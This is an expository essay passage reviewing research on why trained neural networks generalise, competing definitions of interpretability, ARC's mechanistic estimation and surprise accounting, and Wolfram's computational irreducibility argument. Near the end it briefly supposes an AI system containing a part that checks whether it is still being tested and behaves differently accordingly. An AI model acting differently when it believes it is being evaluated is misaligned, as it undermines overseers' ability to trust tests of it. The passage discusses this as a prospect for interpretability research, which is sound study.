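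In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested a more detailed version of this idea, asking whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as random weights that fit the data would produce it. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 other images, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions. They trained the network a million times, starting from different random weights each time.

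Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers sampled from a Gaussian process, the known distribution that the outputs of very wide networks follow under random weights. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results under both gradient descent and this sampling. The two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

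This agreement is impressive, given that the average probability of the 10³⁰ functions is about 10⁻³⁰. But the comparison relies on an approximation for very wide networks and covers only answers to 100 images. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the training method. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and an infinitely wide network, did not find functions that made up about a third of the results of ordinary training.

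### The volume around one trained network

The Gaussian process gives no direct measure of the volume around a particular trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate it by starting at the trained weights and moving away in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a fixed small amount. They repeat this in many directions. If r is the distance travelled and n is the number of weights, the ordinary volume of the surrounding region is

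V = (A/n) × the average of rⁿ,

where A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. They adapt the formula to weight each point by its probability under random initialisation.

The exponent makes the estimate difficult. With 31 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A few rare directions therefore determine the result, and a plain random sample almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use statistics that the training program already records to sample more often from directions in which changing the weights has little effect, then correct for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimates greatly, though nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes.

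For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour at one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the model's 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes about one billion bits, so the estimate is not the shortest description of the model. It is more useful for comparisons. During Pythia's training, the estimated volume dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly, as one would expect if the model was becoming more complex as it learned.

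They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One was trained normally, and the other, a "poisoned" network, was also rewarded for failing on a separate set of images, much as in the Goldstein experiment above. The poisoned network too did worse on new images. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, then fell below it at around 30,000 steps. At about the same point, its error on the separate set diverged strongly from its error on ordinary new images. The final result fits the volume hypothesis, because the overfitted network had the smaller volume, but it does not show that ordinary training avoided such networks because of their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false.

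The hypothesis only ranks solutions to the same problem. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, it does not predict how the absolute volume of a solution changes with the size of the dataset, so comparisons across different amounts of data need more care.

### What gradient descent adds

Researchers have tested the volume hypothesis directly by replacing gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis under this name in 2022, found that guessing did about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein later traced that result to flaws in the set-up and found that guessing did worse, especially in wide networks.

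*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that both outcomes are possible. It studies a simplified problem in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a limited set of measurements. As the network gets wider, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the measurements, at least for activations such as tanh. In the simplest case, this happens because each entry in the table is a sum of many random products, and in a very wide network the entries become independent, so the known ones carry no information about the rest. As the network gets deeper, guessing improves until it is perfect, under a suitable scaling of the weights. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

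The amount of training data also matters, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while a study by Yang and colleagues that supported the hypothesis had used many more. Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 so that the number of settings was finite. Even their smallest network had 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. They could then work out how many settings produce each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it in order to visit all combinations equally often.

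For the smallest network on handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image compares with the test accuracy from gradient descent as follows.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

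Across three networks and two sets of images, the gap was 21–30 points with 30 images and fell to 5–14 points with 600, although in one case it grew between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that typical fitting weights come closer to matching it as data accumulate. How far the gap closes in practice remains open, because 600 images is a tiny dataset and the weights of ordinary networks are not limited to two values.

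Training can also favour simplicity in other ways. For example, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that looking for the network with the smallest possible weights that fits the data already strongly favours functions with short programs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that classical learning theory proves a link between the simplicity of a whole class of models and success on new data, but that the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models and have no comparable proof.

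### Simple functions, unreadable weights

Even if networks with random weights always computed simple functions, this would not show that the networks are interpretable. Every complexity score in the seven-input experiments measures the list of 128 outputs, not the weights that produce it.

Suppose one random draw in a hundred gives a network that always answers "true". Learning that a network is one of these rules out 99% of the possible weight settings, which is less than seven bits of information. Writing down its 2,000 or so weights takes tens of thousands of bits. Its weights are therefore almost as patternless as those of any other random draw, even though a single word describes its behaviour.

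The volume argument may count against readable weights. A function is common among random networks because many weight settings produce it, and nearly all of those settings are disordered. By contrast, the sawtooth network computes a function with a huge number of linear regions, but its weights repeat one simple fold, and a person can understand the whole design in a few minutes. A little noise ruins it. Trained weights are not random, so they may contain structure that random ones lack, but neither the bound on P(f) nor an estimate of volume can show whether a person could understand that structure.

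With seven inputs, one can ignore the weights and avoid the problem by running the network on all 128 input combinations. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, too many for anyone to list the network's output for each. A network that sorts such images may compute a function with a very short description, and its owner may have no way to find that description.

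## What counts as an interpretable network

A network can compute a simple function with weights that nobody can read. Whether such a network is interpretable depends on the definition, and researchers use several. Some concern what a person can follow or put into words, and others concern what a computer can work out. Four test cases bring out the differences:

- a lookup table with an answer for every combination of 30 true-or-false inputs, which makes about a billion rows, each filled in by tossing a coin
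- a decision tree with about a million leaves, which reaches each answer through 20 yes-or-no tests
- a random network with 327,680 weights, one of the sizes that Wu and colleagues used
- the hand-made network for "if x then y else z", with misleading names on its two hidden units.

### Following the calculation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the prediction in reasonable time. The limit can apply to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. The lookup table and the decision tree are far too big to take in as a whole, but a single prediction needs only one lookup in the table or 20 tests in the tree. The random network exceeds both limits. Each prediction uses all of its weights, and at ten seconds per multiplication, a person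 would need 38 days without a break to work through one.

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human abilities are so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is interpretable by nature. A small neural network can be easier to follow than a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with many inputs.

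Simulatability depends almost entirely on the architecture. A person can step through an eleven-weight network whatever its weights are, but cannot step through one with a billion weights unless nearly all of them are zero. So either nearly all the models of an architecture are simulatable or nearly none are. A person can also simulate a model without understanding it. Anyone with a calculator can run the trained eleven-weight network in a few minutes, but Poole and Mackworth found it difficult to explain why it works.

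### Parts with meanings

Lipton calls a model "decomposable" if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a test in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Requiring meaningful inputs rules out models that rely on anonymous or heavily processed data. Linear models often need such data to match the accuracy of deep networks, so they can lose this kind of transparency. Even a weight that looks clear can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

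Research on features and circuits aims at something like decomposability, where the parts are combinations of units. The definition doesn't limit the number of parts, so the million-leaf tree is decomposable if its tests are meaningful. The lookup table is too, because each row gives the answer for one input. The random network almost certainly isn't, because each unit adds up the units before it in arbitrary proportions.

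Suppose someone labels the hand-made network's first hidden unit "x is false", when it actually detects that x and y are both true. The network is still decomposable, because a correct description of the unit exists, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand how the network works.

### Whether names make a model interpretable

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that names give a false sense of understanding in much larger models as well. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use these names, and replacing them with random strings leaves every answer the same, but the names make the diagram look much easier to interpret than a neural network.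 The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth holds that interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world, so checking whether a variable named "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron detects them. He suggests we are lucky that deep learning is ahead of its rivals, because unlabelled neurons at least make it obvious that we don't know what they represent.

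One respondent accepts the argument but considers the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the models need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable. The respondent argues that logical and probabilistic models look clear today because they are small, and that versions powerful enough to match human abilities would have billions of unlabelled parts learned from data.

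Some variable names are also justified by where the variables' values come from. If the value of "season" comes from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, we know what both variables mean without studying the model. We can know what a neural network's inputs mean in the same way, but not what its hidden units mean.

Part of the disagreement is about what interpretability is for. A hand-written program might report a tree whenever a picture contains enough green pixels. Its mechanism is clear, and anyone who reads it can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. But by Wentworth's standard, it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because its output does not reliably track trees. An engineer looking for faults may care more about the mechanism, while someone who wants to know how a system represents the world needs the correspondence Wentworth describes.

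### Questions a computer can answer quickly

Another approach considers how hard it is to answer exact questions about a model's decisions, without involving human readers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might want to know the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, which of its properties were enough to guarantee rejection, or what share of papers with a certain property are accepted.

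For models with true-or-false inputs, they make these questions precise:

- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k of the input's values change the output?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** are there at most k values in the input that guarantee the output, whatever the other values are?
- **Counting completions:** if some values are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output "true"?

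For the input x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, the hand-made network outputs "true". Changing y alone makes the output "false", so the smallest change that flips the output is to one value. The values x = 1 and y = 1 together guarantee "true" whatever z is, and no single value does, so the smallest sufficient reason has two values. If only x = 1 is fixed, two of the four combinations of y and z give "true".

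Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to one of these questions, if answering the question for the first class is in an easier complexity class. They compare single neurons and multilayer perceptrons with a family of diagrams that includes decision trees. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, researchers know of no fast method and believe that none exists.

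| Question | Decision trees | Single neurons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Believed harder than NP |
| Counting completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and #P-complete problems are their counterparts for counting solutions.

Finding the smallest change that flips the answer is easy for a single neuron, because each input adds a fixed amount to its sum. A program works out how far changing each input would push the sum towards the opposite answer, and changes the most effective inputs first. This no longer works with hidden layers, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. ReLU units can also imitate any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x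 and y", as in the hand-made network. So a network can contain any puzzle that can be written as a circuit, and questions about the network can be as hard to answer as the puzzle is to solve.

Deeper networks can be less interpretable. Barceló and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture, that among networks with limited numerical precision, those with six layers are strictly more interpretable than those with 36 when the task is to find the smallest change to an input that alters the output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this approach to models that combine several smaller ones, and *ExplAIner* (2026) extends it with a query language for explaining classifiers.

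These results fit the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but we can learn little from them about typical networks. They concern the hardest cases in each class, and a class can contain a few very hard networks while the rest are easy. For example, the hand-made network is a multilayer perceptron, and eight runs are enough to answer every question about it. The table doesn't show whether a random network is closer to the easy cases or the hard ones. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on worst cases, and they don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

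Another weakness of the definition is that it rates a billion-row lookup table as highly interpretable, because it measures time relative to the size of the model. The table is already as long as the list of possible inputs, so even a brute-force search for the smallest sufficient reason takes a number of steps that is at most roughly the square of the number of rows. Misleading input names don't affect the result, because the definition treats inputs as numbered positions.

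### Deducing behaviour from the weights

ARC's definition also does not depend on human readers. For ARC, explaining a network's behaviour means being able to predict it from the weights by deduction, and ARC calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

An example from number theory shows how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want to estimate the average score, and 100 numbers chosen at random include 60 with +1 and 40 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2, by assuming that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate might instead start by presuming that both scores are equally common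 and that the scores are independent of each other. The 100 known scores add up to 20 and the billion or so others count as zero, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If these presumptions were wrong, the estimate would change only after someone identified the structure that makes them wrong.

Knowing a network's structure can make such estimates far more efficient than sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, the alarm goes off for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by sampling the detector's output would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

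A mechanistic estimate is deliberately weaker than a proof. The circuit of curve detectors in InceptionV1 suggests that a later unit detects curves because an earlier one does. A proof would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to assume that no such unit exists until someone points one out. ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction, including incidental ones.

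The million-leaf tree is easy to understand in this sense. If no path tests the same input twice, each leaf covers exactly 1/2²⁰ of all inputs, so counting the "true" leaves gives the exact share of inputs for which the answer is true. For the coin-toss table, a program can guess that half the answers are true and will typically be off by about 0.0015 percentage points.

### Surprise accounting

A mechanistic estimate can be poor. If a network has to choose between ten options, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at it. ARC therefore needs a measure of quality. One option is to compare an estimate's error with that of sampling for the same amount of computing, which is the basis of its "matching sampling principle". Another is surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained and also charges for the explanation itself:

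total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so each correct guess about a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, yet the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise.

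Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate takes one bit, since it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs true for three quarters of random inputs, which makes the result much less surprising. Each of the eight inputs has a NOT gate in exactly one half, and after the inputs, the NOT gates in the two halves match. Checking this takes 15 more bits and raises the expected share of true outputs only to 78%. Finally, every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which takes seven bits to check. Together, these facts mean that the two halves always compute opposite values, so one of them must be true.

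| Explanation | Bits spent on it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC judges whether 23 bits is good enough by comparing that total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Picking one of 2ᵏ equally likely options takes k bits of selection. The circuit's designer built one half at random, made the other half its exact opposite and joined them with an OR gate. These steps fixed the same 23 choices that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

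ARC applies the same standard to trained networks such as those in *AlgZoo*. It counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. The selection cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is 13,824 for a network with 432 weights of 32 bits each.

By this standard, a lookup table can be a full explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation of its answers shorter than the list itself. But if the table contains sums, the rule for addition explains them in far fewer bits. The coin-toss table needs no explanation, because nobody selected its answers.

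The totals in surprise accounting depend on a choice of measure, as does the meaning of "most networks". The first step adds one bit only if AND and OR gates are assumed to be equally likely. If nine gates in ten were assumed to be OR gates, it would add about 0.15 bits.

### Explanations that nobody can read

Surprise accounting does not require an explanation to be short enough for a person to understand. ARC expects that an explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It would be in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to produce the estimates. ARC contrasts this with almost all other interpretability research, which aims for partial human understanding, and concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

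Some definitions of an interpretable network depend on human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. By contrast, a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

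The right view depends on the purpose. An algorithm that reads a trillion-number explanation would be enough to estimate how often a network will cause a disaster, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to contest a refused loan. Neither kind of full explanation exists for large models today. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems is to run it.

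Even if a network has a good explanation, there may be no practical way to find it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from the code than from running it. Studying a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by building the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears in the weights.

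### Structure and randomness

Description length counts both structure and noise. A string of a million coin tosses has almost the greatest description length possible for a string of its length, but the phrase "a million coin tosses" describes all of its structure. Another measure, sophistication, counts only the structural part.

The idea is to describe a string x in two steps. A program first specifies a set S that contains x, and further bits then pick out x from the other members of S. If S has |S| members, this takes

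K(S) + log₂|S| bits,

where K(S) is the description length of S. The sophistication of x is roughly the smallest K(S) for which this total is still close to K(x), the shortest description of x. The remaining bits then look random.

For the million coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of that length. It takes a few words to specify, and the remaining million bits of the description are noise. If we instead toss a coin half a million times and write each result twice in a row, the set of all million-digit strings is no longer good enough, because picking out one member takes a million bits, about twice the length of the shortest description. The set of million-digit strings made of doubled digits works, and it is also easy to specify. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, as does a string of a million zeros. A string has high sophistication only if the pattern itself takes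 many bits to describe.

The same applies to weights. "Every weight comes from a bell curve with variance 2/n" describes all the structure in a random network, although listing the weights takes millions of bits. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests explaining a trained network the same way, with a more structured distribution from which its weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that the idea works quite in this form, since the important structure might be in something the network computes from its weights rather than in the weights themselves.

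Like description length, sophistication is uncomputable, and it can also miss structure that matters. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, used no outside training data. A short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed could in principle reproduce all its weights, so its structure has a very short description. But running the program means repeating the training, and the program doesn't explain how the finished network chooses a move. Versions of the measure that limit the program's running time avoid this problem. ARC speculates that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. It calls this idea half-baked and has no non-trivial example that it fully understands.

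### Random networks under each definition

The definitions give conflicting answers for the random network with 327,680 weights.

| Definition | Is the random network interpretable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No | One prediction takes 327,680 multiplications |
| Decomposability | Almost certainly not | The units combine their inputs in arbitrary proportions |
| Fast answers to exact questions | Unknown | The proofs cover only the hardest networks |
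| Mechanistic estimates | Yes, for the average output | An algorithm can deduce it from the weights |
| Surprise accounting | Yes, for the average output | Nothing was selected, so the explanation can be empty |
| Low sophistication | Yes | One sentence describes all the structure |

All three positive answers hold because a random network contains so little to explain. They would not help anyone understand why the network gave a particular output for a particular input, beyond repeating the arithmetic.

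Training can therefore make a network more interpretable by one definition and less by another. It can produce units that respond to curves, which brings the network closer to decomposability. But training also selects the weights, and each bit of selection may add structure that a full explanation in ARC's sense must cover.

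## Whether an opaque network must be hard to predict

A network is opaque if nobody knows how its weights produce its behaviour. It is hard to predict if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Networks are often both, but a network can be either one without the other.

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | The hand-made network for "if x then y else z" | The centre column of Rule 30, a cellular automaton |
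| Opaque | The average error of a trained image classifier | The next move of AlphaZero in a game of chess |

A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an amateur mathematics site, describes the rule called Rule 30. A cell is black in the next row if its left neighbour is black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the rule turns a single black cell into 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look like a series of coin tosses.

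The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram had studied the rule for decades when he invited the public to prove some basic facts about this column in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). According to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, he offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common on average, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n steps of computation. The obvious method is to fill in the rows above the cell, which takes on the order of n² steps. No known formula skips those rows, and nobody has proved even that the column never repeats.

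### Single outputs, averages and rare events

How predictable a system is depends on what we want to know about it. A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the prospects for understanding advanced AI, observes that we can tell AlphaZero will win even though we cannot tell which moves it will make without running it.

Averages are often easy to predict even when single outputs are not. Suppose an opaque classifier gets 200 out of 10,000 randomly chosen test images wrong. We can then estimate its error rate at about 2%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, without examining its weights. The estimate holds only for images drawn in the same way as the test images.

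Rule 30 behaves similarly. Of the first billion cells in its centre column, 500,025,038 are black, according to Wolfram's counts, reproduced in Tech in Japan's *$30,000 for solving the problems of Rule 30 for cellular automata*. That share is within 0.003 percentage points of half, about as close as a billion fair coin tosses would typically come. So we can predict the share of black cells very accurately, although we cannot prove that it will stay near half.

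Rare events are much harder to predict. If a network fails disastrously on one input in a billion, 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss the failure. It would take about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. Opacity and unpredictability are more closely linked for such events, because knowing the mechanism may be the only practical way to estimate their rate. ARC aims to make such mechanistic estimates without requiring a person to understand the network.

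### Prediction without understanding

In one case from neuroscience, better prediction came with less understanding. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) compares older, hand-written models of the brain with neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity. It takes its test for understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

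Some devices read signals from the brain's motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm. An early method for decoding these signals assumed that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction of movement, and it added up the preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron was firing. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. Engineers used versions of this method for nearly three decades, even though it made false assumptions about how firing rates vary and how preferred directions are distributed. A recurrent network trained on the same kind of signals makes no assumptions about what the neurons represent, and it gets users to their targets faster than a leading conventional method. However, its builders cannot describe how firing relates to movement without running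 the network.

Models of the visual system developed in the same way. Older models add up the light that falls on different parts of a neuron's field of view. They work fairly well for dots and bars but fail on photographs. Researchers then trained networks on 25 minutes of moving images, and these networks accurately predicted how neurons in the retina would respond to new images. Even a network trained only on flickering noise made fairly good predictions for natural scenes.

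Chirimuuta expects this trade-off to last. Even if someone extracted the full equation from a trained network, it would have so many non-linear terms that a scientist could not see at a glance what changing one of them would do. The claim applies to complicated systems that researchers want to predict outside controlled conditions. Elsewhere in science, a single model can be both accurate and intelligible.

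These cases show that a model can predict accurately without being intelligible. They are weaker evidence that the trained networks have no intelligible explanation, because an equation that we can't grasp at a glance may still have parts that we can usefully describe.

### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than carrying out all its steps. *The limited upside of interpretability* takes its definition from the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who describe systems whose "intervening computations cannot be bypassed using a simplified model". The motion of an idealised planet around a star is reducible because, as Pioneer Works' *Picture This* explains, we can use a formula to calculate the planet's position after a million revolutions without following the first 999,999.

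Some cellular automata are reducible too. In Rule 90, a new cell is black when the cells to its upper left and upper right have different colours. Starting from one black cell, only every other cell in a row can be black. If we number those cells in row n from 0 to n, cell k is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. We can therefore find any cell in row one million by comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits, instead of filling in a million rows. No comparable method is known for Rule 30.

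An irreducible process need not involve chance. Rule 30 gives the same pattern every time. Irreducibility is very hard to prove, because a proof has to exclude every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of. Even the irreducibility of Rule 30 is still a conjecture, and the third prize question asks for a proof of this kind.

### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), uses this idea to argue that trained networks usually have no explanation. The argument has four steps:

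1. Even very simple programs commonly carry out irreducible computations, so such computations are typical of what training can find.
2. Training keeps whatever improves the results, whether or not anyone could understand it.
3. A trained model is therefore usually an irreducible computation that happens to give the right answers.
4. An irreducible computation has no general explanation. One can trace its steps and see that it works, but there is no high-level account of why.

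Wolfram compares training to building a wall out of stones that happen to be lying around. In his comparison, the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He also thinks that irreducibility helps training succeed, because it provides so much variety that some change nearly always leads out of a dead end. In his view, training restricted to understandable solutions would probably lose much of its power.

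He allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that simple laws can describe. The gas laws, for example, hold even though nobody can follow the individual molecules. But he doubts that the regularities in a trained network will concern anything people want to know about it.

### Experiments with rule arrays

The evidence comes from models much simpler than neural networks. A rule array is a grid like the one a cellular automaton fills in, except that each position can use either of two rules. The choice of rule at each position plays the role of a weight. To train the array, a program switches the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the switch unless it makes the result worse.

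In one experiment, Wolfram wanted a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The procedure easily found arrays that did this, and different runs found different ones. Some were simple, but most produced a complicated pattern that happened to end at the right time. Random switching normally missed a very simple solution, which uses the second rule at one well-chosen position and the first rule everywhere else.

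Another array learned a numerical function that jumps between fixed values. The position of a black cell encoded the input in the top row and the output in the bottom row. After 50,000 attempted switches, the array came close to the right answers, but Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism.

Arrays made of AND and XOR can compute any Boolean function that gives "false" when all its inputs are false. One of these is the function that Rule 30 applies to three neighbouring cells x, y and z, which we can write as

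x XOR y XOR z XOR (y AND z).

An array built from this formula is easy to read, but it is considerably larger than the arrays that training produces. The smallest possible arrays for this function are smaller still. There are only two, and neither has any obvious structure, so a search for the smallest solution would not have found a readable one.

The experiments show that trial and error can solve a problem without producing anything an engineer would recognise as a design. The claim that the solutions have no explanation has much weaker support, because it comes from looking at pictures of them. A function of three inputs has only eight cases, and a person can trace all eight through a small array. The eleven trained weights for "if x then y else z" looked just as messy, yet they had an explanation.

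### How common irreducible computations are

Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler notes that most of the 256 cellular automata of Rule 30's type produce patterns that die out, repeat or form nested shapes. If every rule is weighted equally, the typical one is reducible. Larger families may have a higher share of complicated rules, so whether the typical rule is reducible depends on the family and how its rules are weighted, as with other claims about "most" programs.

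The closest evidence for neural networks is that ReLU networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. This counts against the idea that training picks from a space full of complex behaviour. It does not refute Wolfram, because a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

### Networks of fixed depth

Irreducibility concerns how the work of predicting a process grows as the process runs for longer, but a network with a fixed number of layers always runs for the same number of steps. A computer can run even the random network with 327,680 weights in a fraction of a second, whatever the input. Perhaps no smaller network computes the same function, which would limit how far anyone could compress it but would not make it harder to predict over time.

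Wolfram treats rule arrays as the counterpart of networks in which data pass through each layer once. Ordinary cellular automata, which apply one rule at every step, correspond to recurrent networks. The long-run behaviour of Rule 30 is therefore a better guide to recurrent networks than to the multilayer perceptrons that most of his experiments imitate.

Large language models fall in between. Each pass through the layers has a fixed length, but the model adds only one word or piece of a word per pass and then reads the result back in, so a long answer can take thousands of passes. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly locates irreducibility in the interaction between a future AI system and its surroundings. According to the essay, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in exactly the environment in question. Irreducibility of this kind is more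 plausible than irreducibility within a single pass, but the essay supports it by analogy with ecosystems and does not prove it for any AI system.

### What the search tends to find

Training selects for results, as Wolfram says, but the search method also affects which solutions it finds. In one experiment, he replaced random switching with steepest descent, which tests every possible single switch and makes the best one. When it started from an array with the same rule everywhere, it found a solution to a lifetime problem that he describes as very "mechanical", if slow. On the numerical function, steepest descent nearly always got stuck. So whether the result is readable depends on the method, the starting point and the task. These experiments cannot show what gradient descent does in a large network.

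The lifetime task is also unusual. A pattern that has to end at step 50 can do so in many ways, and training on the task doesn't favor any one of them. Photographs, by contrast, contain edges, curves and objects that a network can detect and use for many different images.

### Explanations of irreducible processes

Even if a trained network carries out an irreducible computation, so that there is no shortcut to any particular output, there may still be a good explanation of why it works. For example, a program that sorts a million numbers by comparing pairs needs about 18 million comparisons for a typical list, and no other method of comparing pairs can do much better. Yet a few sentences can explain why the program always puts the numbers in order. An explanation like this covers what all the outputs have in common, so it doesn't require a shortcut to any one of them.

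Some properties of a network may also be roughly predictable. Beckage and colleagues point out that one can roughly predict the overall mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. But they warn that most ecosystems probably have too few components, and too many local effects, for averaging to work as well as it does in a gas.

The commenter who mentioned AlphaZero hopes that inspecting a system's details could lead to coarse predictions of this kind. Researchers might find a part of an AI system that checks whether the system is still being tested, and find that altering this part drastically changes the system's behaviour. They would then know something important, even if they couldn't predict any individual action. The commenter considers this example unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility does not rule it out.

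### Structure that comes from the domain

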